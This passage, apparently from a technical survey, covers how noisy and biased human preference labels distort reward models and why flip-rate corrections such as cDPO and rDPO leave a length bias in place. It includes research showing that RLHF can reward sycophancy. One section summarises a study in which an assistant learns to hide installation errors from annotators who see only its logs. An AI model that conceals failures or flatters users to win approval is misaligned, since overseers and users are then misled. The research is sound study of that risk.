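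No annotator favoured B or any of its features. A constant flip rate could not have produced this reversal, because it would have shrunk both leads by the same rule and kept their order. Adding direct comparisons between A and B can correct the order. If annotators flip 30% of those too, A wins 60% of them, and with equal numbers of all three comparisons, A leads by only 0.19 points instead of 1.10.

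A linear score can acquire a weight on length in this way. Suppose the score can use only quality and length, and the better response in every pair leads by 2.20 in quality. In half of the pairs, the responses are equally long, and annotators flip 5% of the labels. In the other half, the better response is also four units longer, and annotators flip 30%. The resulting log-odds of preferring the better response are 1.82 in the first half and 0.66 in the second. A score with a weight of 0.83 on quality and −0.29 on length fits both exactly.

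The weight on length is negative only because the labels are less reliable on pairs with a long response, not because the annotators disliked length. Swapping the two error rates changes the weight to +0.29. The weight becomes zero if the data also contain an equal number of pairs in which the better response is four units shorter, with the same flip rate as the pairs in which it is four units longer. Difficulty-dependent error therefore affects the weight on length only if length and quality are already correlated in the data.

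Some variation in difficulty leaves the order of the scores unchanged. When the log-odds shrink by the same factor on every pair, as in the example from Sun and colleagues, a single set of smaller scores fits every pair. The order can change when some pairs are hard for reasons other than a small gap in quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as typical of preference data, where complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some of that disagreement will reflect taste rather than error, but long proofs and programs are harder to check than short factual answers.

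### Errors that favour the longer response

Directional error can reverse a preference even in a single pair with unlimited labels. Suppose the longer of two responses is truly better with probability 0.4, so careful readers usually choose the shorter one. Annotators flip 5% of the labels when the longer response is better and 30% when the shorter one is. The probability that a label favours the longer response is

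$$0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.30 \times 0.6 = 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56.$$

The shorter response should win 60% of the labels but wins only 44%. A reward model fitted to these labels gives the longer response a reward 0.24 higher, although the shorter one's true reward is 0.41 higher.

Only 20% of the labels are flips. If annotators had flipped labels at a 20% rate regardless of which response was better, the longer response would have received 44% of the labels, and the shorter one would have kept its majority. The table compares the two error patterns for other pairs.

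| Careful judgements favouring the longer response | Labels for it with 20% flips in both directions | Labels for it with 5% and 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 36.5% |
| 31% | 39% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 56% | 69% |
| 90% | 74% | 88.5% |

With equal flip rates, the longer response wins most of the labels only when it is truly better. With unequal rates, it wins whenever more than about 31% of careful judgements favour it. A shorter response can therefore have a true score up to 0.81 points higher and still lose. If its lead is larger, as in the first row, it still wins, but by a much smaller margin.

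Here too, collecting more labels makes the wrong result more likely. With 101 labels, the majority vote would go to the longer response about 89% of the time.

Research on classification shows that when the two flip rates are the same for every item, the observed probability rises linearly with the true one (here it is $0.65\eta + 0.3$), so the items keep their order. Someone who knew the rates could move the threshold between yes and no from 50% to 62.5% and get every answer right. This result doesn't carry over to comparisons.

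The Bradley–Terry model has no adjustable decision threshold. Sun and colleagues explain that because it uses score differences, swapping the two responses reverses the prediction, so equal scores always mean 50%. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 62.5% of the time, the model can match their labels only by giving longer responses higher scores.

### When annotators add a bonus for length

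The example with two fixed flip rates treats a slightly longer response the same as one ten times as long. A more realistic annotator would be swayed more by a larger difference. The resulting bias is particularly simple because it fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator is biased in their own way. An annotator perceives each response's true score plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, centred on zero, for every pair, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true scores. The model therefore allows for biased annotators, as long as their biases don't favour one response over the other on average.

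Now suppose the biases do have a common direction, and every annotator adds 0.3 points per unit of length on top of their random personal bias. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $\ell$ its length. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + 0.3\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big).$$

The score $q + 0.3\,\ell$, quality plus 0.3 times length, matches the observed frequencies for every pair, so it minimizes the log-loss. If the comparisons connect all the responses, the fitted reward can differ from this score only by a constant.

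A response that is one unit worse than another but four units longer scores higher by $-1 + 0.3 \times 4 = 0.2$. Careful readers would choose it 27% of the time, but annotators choose it 55% of the time. Annotators would produce the same 55% rate if they never made a mistake when the longer response was better and flipped 38% of the labels when the shorter one was better. At 0.3 points per unit of length, about three and a third extra units make up for one unit of lost quality.

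The size of the dataset affects only how precisely the model estimates the bonus. Suppose the differences in quality and length within pairs are independent and standard normal. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the fitted weight on length is about 0.07, so most estimates fall between 0.16 and 0.44. With 100,000, it is about 0.007, and most fall between 0.29 and 0.31. The estimate converges on 0.3 because that is the weight annotators used. Sun and colleagues prove that if the labels come from the true reward, a sufficiently flexible neural network trained on enough comparisons also converges to that reward, up to a constant. If the labels come from quality plus a length bonus, the same argument implies that the network converges to that sum.

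A bonus of this size can be hard to notice, because adding 0.3 times length to true quality changes the order of only about 9% of pairs in the same simulated data. Most of these pairs differ little in quality and a lot in length. Such pairs are rare in the simulated data, but they may not be rare among the responses of a policy that has learned to write longer ones.

Other researchers use this additive form for biases in general. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased labeller whose reward is the true weighted sum of 20 features plus an extra weight in one randomly chosen direction. As the extra weight grows, more labels disagree with the true reward. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats the length bonus as one example of a bonus that annotators may give to any attribute, and lets the bonus differ between annotators. If annotators also give a bonus for bullet points, the fitted reward includes it.

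Differences between annotators make the fit less exact. Suppose half of them ignore length and the other half add 0.6 points per unit. In the pair where the worse response is longer, the first group chooses the worse response 27% of the time and the second group chooses it 80% of the time. Together they choose it 54% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.14 instead of the 0.20 that a uniform bonus of 0.3 would give. The bias still reverses the preference, but averaging the two groups' choices gives a different result from averaging their bonuses, and no single set of scores will match the combined labels on every pair.

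### Measuring bias across many responses

A trained policy can produce many responses with a given feature, some good and some bad, so what matters is whether the reward favours the feature on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They study prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that don't. In a mixed pair, an annotator compares an agreeing response $y_1$ with a correcting response $y_0$. For the Bradley–Terry model, their measure of bias on a prompt $x$ is

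$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

the average log-odds with which annotators prefer the agreeing response, over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues compare it with the mean reward gap $\Delta(x)$, which is the average fitted reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones.

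Their Theorem 4 covers the case where some set of scores reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities exactly. The mean reward gap $\Delta(x)$ is then positive if and only if $B(x)$ is positive. As in the length example, with unlimited data the difference in fitted reward between two responses equals the log-odds that annotators choose one over the other. Averaging both sides over all mixed pairs gives $\Delta(x) = B(x)$, so the two match in size as well as sign. If corrections are on average 0.5 points better but annotators add 0.8 points for agreement, the reward favours agreement by 0.3 points.

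This bias depends on how a response relates to its prompt, so balancing the topics in a dataset doesn't remove it. $B(x)$ can be positive both for a user who insists that a policy was a disaster and for one who insists that it was a triumph. The reward model can then learn to favour agreement even if the data contain equal numbers of prompts from each side.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason is important, the bias should be stronger when the people who write the prompts also label the responses, and weaker when someone else labels them. This is a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues do not test.

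It might seem enough to count how often the agreeing response wins. But Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses can win a large majority of mixed comparisons, even 99%, and still receive a lower average reward. For example, suppose 85% of the agreeing responses humour a harmless mistake, and each beats a correction 65% of the time. The other 15% endorse something dangerous, and each wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 56% of all mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are

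$$0.85 \times 0.62 + 0.15 \times (-3.89) = -0.06.$$

The fitted reward slightly favours correction on average, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. $B(x)$ is also difficult to measure directly, because most pairs have only one label, so the observed share is 0% or 100% and its log-odds are infinite. An auditor would need many labels on each pair, or a model to estimate the probabilities.

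Theorem 5 deals with choices that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match exactly, such as those of annotators with different length bonuses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\Delta(x) \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

The reward is therefore sure to favour agreement if $B(x)$ exceeds the last term. If the fit is off by 2 percentage points on average and every probability lies between 10% and 90%, the last term is 0.22. If some probabilities are as extreme as 2% or 98%, it rises to 1.02, and only a very strong bias meets the condition. A weaker bias may still make the reward favour agreement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

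Shapira and colleagues also construct a case where the bias measure and the reward gap have opposite signs, using two agreeing responses, $a$ and $b$, and two correcting ones, $c$ and $d$. Annotators prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time, and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. These preferences are circular, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The 98% preference for $b$ over $d$ raises the average log-odds so much that $B(x)$ is +0.32. But because the scores are also fitted to the other comparisons, $b$ scores only about 0.3 points above $d$. The mean reward gap is −0.07, slightly in favour of correction.

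## Why noisy labels alone cannot separate error from preference

The length bonus of 0.3 points per unit counted as an error only because the example assumed that length had no value in itself. A developer who has only the labels can't assume that. They can see that annotators favor longer answers, but even with more labels they can't tell whether the annotators are making a mistake or people really do like longer answers.

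### One observed share and three unknowns

Even unlimited labels for a pair of responses provide only one number, the share that favours response A. That share depends on three unknowns: how often careful judgement favours A, and how often annotators flip the label in each direction. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which 70% of labels are positive. This could be because the true label is always positive and annotators flip 30% of labels, or because the true label is positive 70% of the time and annotators flip 10% of the positive labels and 23.3% of the negative ones.

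The true preference is not identifiable here, meaning that even unlimited labels of this kind would not determine it, and the range of possible values is wide. Suppose the longer response gets 56% of the labels, and the developer knows that the two flip rates add up to at most 35%. If every error favours the shorter response, careful readers may prefer the longer one as much as $0.56/0.65 = 86\%$ of the time. If every error favours the longer response, the figure may be as low as $(0.56-0.35)/0.65 = 32\%$. Under this limit, the longer response must get more than 67.5% of the labels before the developer can be sure that careful readers usually prefer it.

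A reward model has to fit one set of scores to all the pairs, which rules out some combinations of preferences and errors, but not a consistent length bonus.

### Two worlds with identical labels

In a hypothetical World A, people value length, so the true reward is quality plus 0.3 points per unit of length, and annotators always record their careful judgement. In World B, people don't care about length, so the true reward is quality alone, but annotators mistakenly add 0.3 points per unit of length. In both worlds, the log-odds that an annotator chooses the longer response are its advantage in quality plus 0.3 times its extra length.

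| The longer response is | Careful judgements for it in World A | Careful judgements for it in World B | Labels for it in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally good, 4 units longer | 77% | 50% | 77% |
| 1 point worse, 4 units longer | 55% | 27% | 55% |
| 1 point worse, 2 units longer | 40% | 27% | 40% |

Many different combinations of preference and annotator error can produce the same labels. People might value length at 0.1 points per unit while annotator error adds another 0.2, or they might dislike it at 0.2 points per unit while annotator error adds 0.5. Both combinations add up to 0.3 points per unit, and the labels determine only this sum.

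More data can't help, because each possible dataset has the same probability in both worlds. A developer who initially thinks World B is four times as likely as World A should still think so after a billion labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains the general problem. As the sample grows, the estimated flip rates and true probabilities together reproduce the right label frequencies, but the estimated true probabilities need not approach the real ones. If the developer already knows the flip rates, they do approach the real ones.

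Held-out accuracy, the share of new labels that a model predicts correctly, doesn't help either, and can even be higher for the wrong model. Suppose again that the differences in quality and length within pairs are independent and standard normal. In World B, a reward model with the length bonus predicts about 68.1% of new labels correctly, and one that rightly ignores length predicts 67.2%. Against careful judgements, the unbiased model is more accurate, at 67.5% compared with 66.7% for the biased one. A developer whose test labels come from the same annotators sees only the first comparison and picks the biased model.

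### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

World A needs no theory of annotator error, but that simplicity isn't enough reason to prefer it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a general preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. The observer has to split the behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases.

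Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer pairs it with the right planner. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. They then measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. For example, the person may want nothing and act out of fixed habit, or may want exactly what they do at every moment. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite but systematically acts against those wishes. For preference labels, the mirror image is that people like bad answers and annotators reliably pick the answer people like least.

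The theorem allows any planner, including ones far stranger than real annotators. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only informal arguments for their conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried two narrower assumptions in simulated navigation tasks. One was that the person acts close to optimally, which rules out the mirror image. The other was that the observer knows the person's true reward on some of the tasks. Learning the person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the method required an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

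Assuming that people are close to optimal would bias a method towards World A, where annotators make no errors, and so lead it to treat the length bonus as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. One such assumption, that length has no value in itself, would settle the choice between the two worlds.

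### How much accuracy the ambiguity can cost

Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates for any item. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, for any learning method and any number of noisy labels, there is a case in which the method's expected error rate is at least $\rho/16$ above the best possible. With $\rho = 0.4$, this gap is at least 2.5 percentage points.

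The proof also uses two worlds. Suppose $\rho = 0.4$ and the labels for a certain kind of pair are evenly split. In the first world, careful readers favour A 62.5% of the time and annotators flip 20% of the labels that should go to A, so A gets $0.8 \times 0.625 = 50\%$ of the labels. The second world is the same with A and B swapped. A method that picks A disagrees with careful readers 37.5% of the time in the first world and 62.5% in the second, and picking B reverses these rates. Because the labels are evenly split in both worlds, they can't be used to tell which choice is better.

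Im and Grigas's construction also contains items whose true label is certain. If flip rates were the same for every item, those items would be enough to measure them. But the rates differ between items here, so annotators' error rate on easy pairs doesn't show their error rate on ambiguous ones.

They also prove that training on the noisy labels without correction has an excess error of at most $3\rho$, plus a term that shrinks as data grows. Because both limits are proportional to $\rho$, they describe uncorrected training as optimal when no further assumptions are available. However, the upper limit is 48 times the lower one, and at $\rho = 0.4$ it is 120%, which is higher than any possible error rate. The lower limit is more useful, but it concerns the worst case. Menon and colleagues showed that if the two flip rates are equal on every pair, a flexible enough classifier needn't lose any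 accuracy with unlimited data.

### When annotators see only part of what happened

A developer who knew that annotators add exactly 0.3 points per unit of length could subtract that bonus and recover the true reward. But knowing how annotators judge isn't always enough. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies annotators who see only part of a policy's work. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the annotator reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an annotator who finds no message has to guess whether the assistant skipped the installation or concealed a failure.

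Ordinary training ignores this limited view, so it gives each outcome the value that annotators expect from its log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that scores best by this standard is not truly the best, it must either make its results look better than they are, for example by hiding errors, or make the outcome worse for the user in order to reassure the annotator, for example by printing a long log that the user would rather not read, or both. Some of the preference for length in real labels could arise in a similar way, if annotators take detail as a sign that the work was done.

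Now suppose the developer knows exactly how annotators interpret each log. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the developer can infer only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values from the labels. If annotators think there is an 80% chance that the assistant used normal logging, and the average is 4, both outcomes may be worth 4. But normal logging could also be worth 5 and suppressed errors 0, or normal logging 3 and suppressed errors 8. A policy trained on the last pair of values would learn to suppress errors, and even unlimited comparisons would not rule that pair out.

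In a second example, the ambiguity disappears. The assistant installs another package and can choose a short or a long log. The total reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps, and no such sum can produce the one combination of values that the labels leave open. Whether the labels are sufficient therefore depends on the task as well as on the annotators.

Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations in which they gave the training method the simulated annotator's beliefs. This method found the truly best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the reward was still ambiguous. These conditions favour the method because real annotators' beliefs are unknown and vary from person to person. If no ambiguity remains, though, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the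 reward.

### What an experiment would have to change

An experiment might separate the two worlds even if passive data can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) compares observing with intervening in a simple setting where a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

Some users mistake a fixed share of failures for successes. If a user sees 40% of failures as successes, an option that works half the time seems to work 70% of the time. Their choices then follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the choices can tell the two users apart better than guessing.

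Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a user with confirmation bias who is already nearly certain that it is good explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. With enough forced failures, the observer can tell these two users apart as reliably as desired, provided the user is confident enough at the start. The test doesn't detect users with a fixed bias who overlook successes but never mistake a failure for a success, because they react to forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

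The proofs assume a particular rule for how users learn and choose, so they don't apply directly to annotators. But a constant length bonus resembles the fixed bias, since it doesn't depend on what the annotator already believes, and the choice of intervention matters here too. One experiment would add two units of text to randomly chosen responses without changing their quality. This would raise the log-odds of choosing those responses by 0.6 in both worlds, so the experiment would measure how much length influences the labels but couldn't show whether that influence is error or preference.

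A more informative experiment keeps the responses the same and changes how well the annotators can judge them. The developer could give annotators more time, reference material or a machine to run the code on. In World A the weight on length would stay at 0.3, because the annotators were already reporting their careful judgement. In World B it would fall, reaching zero if the help made the annotators fully careful.

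### When three labels per pair are enough

Most preference datasets have one label per pair. A developer who collects labels from several annotators for each pair can estimate the flip rates if each pair has one right answer, the annotators' errors are independent given that answer, and the pairs the developer pools have the same flip rates.

Suppose the longer response is truly better in a share $w$ of such pairs. Each annotator chooses it with probability $a$ when it is better and $b$ when it isn't. The probabilities that one, two or three annotators all choose the longer response are

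$$wa+(1-w)b, \qquad wa^2+(1-w)b^2, \qquad wa^3+(1-w)b^3.$$

One label gives one equation for three unknowns. A second label adds an equation but still leaves many solutions, as these two explanations show.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response truly better | 40% | 50% |
| Flips when the longer response is better | 5% | 12% |
| Flips when the shorter response is better | 30% | 24% |
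| One annotator chooses the longer response | 56% | 56% |
| Two annotators both choose it | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Three annotators all choose it | 35.9% | 34.6% |

The third label separates them, although measuring such a small difference reliably takes thousands of pairs. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove more generally that three labels are necessary and sufficient under these conditions, as long as the labels are informative. For a choice between two responses, labels are informative if annotators choose the longer one at different rates depending on whether it is better. Swapping "better" and "worse" throughout still gives the same probabilities, but assuming that annotators do better than chance removes this ambiguity.

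The first condition excludes matters of taste. In Worlds A and B, careful readers may disagree, so each annotator has their own true preference. Three people's labels are then three independent draws with the same probability. In the pair where the longer response gets 55% of the labels, all three annotators choose it $0.55^3 \approx 17\%$ of the time in either world. Repeated labels can therefore help find mistakes about whether a command runs, but they can't determine whether people like long answers.

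Developers with only one label per item sometimes borrow labels from similar items. Liu, Cheng and Zhang explain that this works if an item and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label and the same flip rates. They cite earlier work in which more than 99% of items had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours when the similarity measure was based on clean labels, and around 80% did when it was based on noisy ones. Pairs of programs are less likely to meet this condition, since a one-line change can reverse the right answer without making the pair look much different.

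*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the weaker assumption that similar items have similar flip rates. This narrows the possibilities but doesn't separate error from preference, because a steady length bonus also produces similar flip rates on similar pairs.

### How a shared bias defeats repeated labels

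The independence condition fails when the same feature misleads all annotators. Suppose the longer response is better in 40% of pairs. In another 20%, it has a serious flaw that no annotator notices, so it seems better to all of them. In the remaining 40%, the shorter response is better and every annotator can tell. Annotators choose the response that seems better to them, apart from random slips on 5% of labels.

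A developer who applies the three-label method to these votes will get the clear but wrong answer that the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and that annotators flip 5% of labels in both directions. When the shorter response is actually better, annotators flip 35% of the labels, because they flip 95% in the third of those cases with a hidden flaw and 5% in the rest. The method correctly recovers which response seems better, but the votes alone cannot show that this differs from which response is better.

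Majority voting has the same weakness. It reduces errors when annotators err independently and each is more likely than not to be right about the pair being labeled. On the pairs with a hidden flaw, a single annotator chooses the wrong response 95% of the time, a majority of three chooses it 99.3% of the time, and a majority of seven almost always does. The correct labels on these pairs came only from random slips, which the extra votes remove.

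Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree doesn't help separate error from preference. Three annotators agree on about 86% of the pairs with a hidden flaw, the same rate as on the other pairs. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would keep most of the flawed pairs and trust them more.

### Why automatic error flags are not a count of errors

Some software tries to find wrong labels without having people label the data again. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports results for one such tool, Cleanlab, on five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 3.58% in HelpSteer, NVIDIA's dataset of human ratings. This gap doesn't establish that HH-RLHF has about eleven times the error rate, because some flagged labels may reflect annotators' real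 preferences.

Cleanlab uses confident learning, which trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags a label when the classifier confidently predicts a different one. To estimate the error rate from these disagreements, the method assumes class-dependent noise, in which the chance of a flip depends only on the item's true label. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still calls this assumption standard and says it has worked in practice even where flip rates may vary between items. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that errors in preference data depend on the individual item, so its Cleanlab figures rest on an assumption that the paper rejects.

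A flag means that a label is hard to predict from the other labels, and an error is only one possible reason. The paper's reward models score responses one at a time. The paper counts 321,600 items for HH-RLHF, twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training set, which suggests that each comparison became two items, one labeled "chosen" and one "rejected". This alone can make correct labels look wrong, because a good response is labeled "rejected" if its rival was better. Suppose annotators never make a mistake, the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same quality distribution, and a classifier predicts "chosen" for every response of above-median quality and "rejected" for the rest. The classifier will disagree with 25% of the labels. Cleanlab uses different thresholds, so this isn't an estimate of how many correct labels it would flag, but it shows how a large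 share of flags could arise without errors. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response on its own, so its labels don't have this problem, and the two datasets' percentages aren't comparable.

A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are clean either. Suppose annotators always choose the longer response, but it is better in only 70% of pairs. Then 30% of the labels are wrong, but a classifier that sees both responses can predict every label from length, so it flags none of them. If a few careful annotators sometimes correctly chose the shorter response, those labels would look suspicious instead.

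### Extra information that would settle the question

Several kinds of information can separate error from preference, each under its own conditions:

- Careful judgements on a representative sample of pairs show how often ordinary annotators are wrong and in which direction; Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Instant*, similarly use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often a classifier's own guesses are wrong.
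- A separate measurement of the annotators' bias, such as the size of their mistaken length bonus, lets the developer subtract it.
- Pairs with a known right answer reveal the flip rates on those pairs, and on others if the developer has good reason to think the rates carry over.
- Three or more labels per pair identify the flip rates if each pair has one right answer, annotators err independently and the pooled pairs have the same rates.
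- More time, better tools or a fuller view of what the policy did can show which preferences disappear when the same annotators judge more carefully.
- An explicit assumption about what people value, for example that padding is worth nothing, settles by decision what the labels leave open.

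## Why corrections based on a single flip rate leave the bias in place

A developer who knows that 20% of the labels are wrong can build that number into the training loss, as several published methods do in some form. This can work well when every comparison has the same chance of a flip. It doesn't remove a preference for length, because a single flip rate measures how many labels are wrong but not which response the wrong ones favour.

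In the earlier pair with 5% and 30% flip rates, careful readers favour the longer response 40% of the time, but it gets 56% of the labels. Only 20% of all the labels for the pair are wrong.

Suppose the developer has measured this 20% correctly and uses it as ε. A constant flip rate multiplies the true margin by $1-2\varepsilon$, so the correction divides the observed margin by the same positive number. On a single pair, this can change the size of the winner's lead but not which response wins.

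### Label smoothing

Write $L_A$ for the ordinary log-loss of a label that favours A, and $L_B$ for the log-loss of one that favours B. When the label favours A, label smoothing replaces $L_A$ with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_A + \varepsilon\,L_B.$$

With ε = 0.2, each label counts as 80% of a vote for the recorded winner and 20% of a vote for the loser. Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO (cDPO).

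*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the formula from the assumption of a constant flip rate. If the model gives A probability $\sigma$, the probability of a recorded label for A is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma + \varepsilon(1-\sigma)$. The negative logarithm of this is the exact log-loss for labels with constant flips. By Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is never smaller than the exact loss, so training on it minimizes an upper bound, whose minimum is in a different place from that of the exact loss.

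On the test pair, smoothing fits

$$0.8 \times 0.56 + 0.2 \times 0.44 = 0.536.$$

With smoothing, the longer response still wins, but by 0.14 points instead of 0.24. The lead shrinks because smoothing has the same average effect as flipping another 20% of the labels at random, which weakens real preferences as much as it weakens the bias. If the error rate really had been a constant 20%, the longer response would have received 44% of the labels, and smoothing would have raised the fitted share to 46.4%, further from the true 40%.

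Smoothing is more useful against overfitting. Most pairs have only one label, and the ordinary log-loss of that label keeps falling as the score gap grows, so a flexible model can become more and more confident in a wrong label. With ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss of a single label is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 80%. This limits the harm one wrong label can do, but if many wrong labels favour longer responses, their effects still add up.

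### An unbiased loss that enlarges the error

To recover the true preference instead of weakening it further, Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO). It adapts a 2013 method for classification that Natarajan helped to develop. When the label favours A, the loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_A - \varepsilon\,L_B}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The same formula works for training a separate reward model. It is unbiased in the sense that, on average over the flips, it equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. To see why, suppose careful judgement favours A. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the record is right and the loss is as above. With probability ε the record says B, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ change places. The average is

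$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_A - \varepsilon L_B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_B - \varepsilon L_A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L_A,$$

because the $L_B$ terms cancel and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$.

For this to work in every case, labels must flip at the rate ε both when A is truly better and when B is. In the test pair, the rates are 5% and 30%, and ε is 20%. The average corrected loss is then $1.25\,L_{\text{long}} - 0.25\,L_{\text{short}}$ when the longer response is truly better, and $0.83\,L_{\text{short}} + 0.17\,L_{\text{long}}$ when the shorter one is. Weighting these by 40% and 60% gives $0.6\,L_{\text{long}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{short}}$, which is what clean labels would give if careful readers favoured the longer response 60% of the time. The formula for a constant rate leads to the same answer directly:

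$$\frac{0.56 - 0.20}{0.60} = 0.60.$$

The uncorrected estimate was 16 percentage points too high, and the corrected one is 20 points too high. Other choices of ε don't help.

| Assumed flip rate | Smoothing fits | Unbiased loss fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 56% |
| 10% | 54.8% | 57.5% |
| 20% | 53.6% | 60% |
| 30% | 52.4% | 65% |
| 40% | 51.2% | 80% |

The unbiased loss would fit the true 40% only with ε = 0.8, but the method requires a rate below one half. A developer who knows both flip rates can recover the true value, since $(0.56-0.30)/(1-0.05-0.30) = 0.40$. But a developer who knows only the 20% average can't tell how the errors divide between the two directions.

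Chowdhury and colleagues also compare the weight each label gets in the gradient. If the model gives a label probability $p$, the weight is $1-p$ under the ordinary log-loss, $1-p-\varepsilon$ under smoothing, and $1-p+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under the unbiased loss. They acknowledge that the unbiased loss makes flipped labels push the model harder in the wrong direction, but argue that correct labels outweigh them because fewer than half of the labels are flips. Only 20% of the test pair's labels are flips, but 56% of all its labels favour the longer response, so the larger weight moves the model faster in the wrong direction.

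These corrections also do not remove the earlier bonus of 0.3 points per unit of length. When annotators split evenly between two responses, both losses keep the predicted preference at 50%, so the same extra length still makes up for one point of quality. When two responses are equally good and one is four units longer, annotators choose the longer one 77% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the unbiased loss raises the predicted preference to 84%, as though each unit of length were worth 0.41 points.

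When errors do occur at a constant rate, the method works. It turns an observed 44% back into 40%, and it would restore the correct order in the first section's example, where 20% flips put response D below A. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it by training GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the preferences flipped at random. A separate sentiment model provided the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. When they instead trained a reward model and then a policy, the average was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

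The correction needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels to guarantee the same quality of policy, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is about 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. If the errors favour length, the extra data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value, 60%.

The theory treats ε as known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Held-out labels from the same annotators can't show that the test pair's winner is wrong, because the annotators chose the longer response in 56% of those labels too, and the model predicts that it will win at every allowed value of ε.

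Correcting with a single flip rate can distort the fitted scores even when errors depend only on difficulty. In the earlier example of two 90–10 pairs, annotators flipped 5% of the labels in the first (the wrong date) and 30% in the second (the hidden bug). With the unbiased loss set to the average rate of 17.5%, fitting the first pair would require a probability of 105%, and fitting the second would require 75%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the loss on the first pair has no minimum, and training can widen that pair's score gap indefinitely. The better response still wins in both pairs, but the fitted preference is far too strong in the first and still too weak in the second.

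### Losses that need no flip rate

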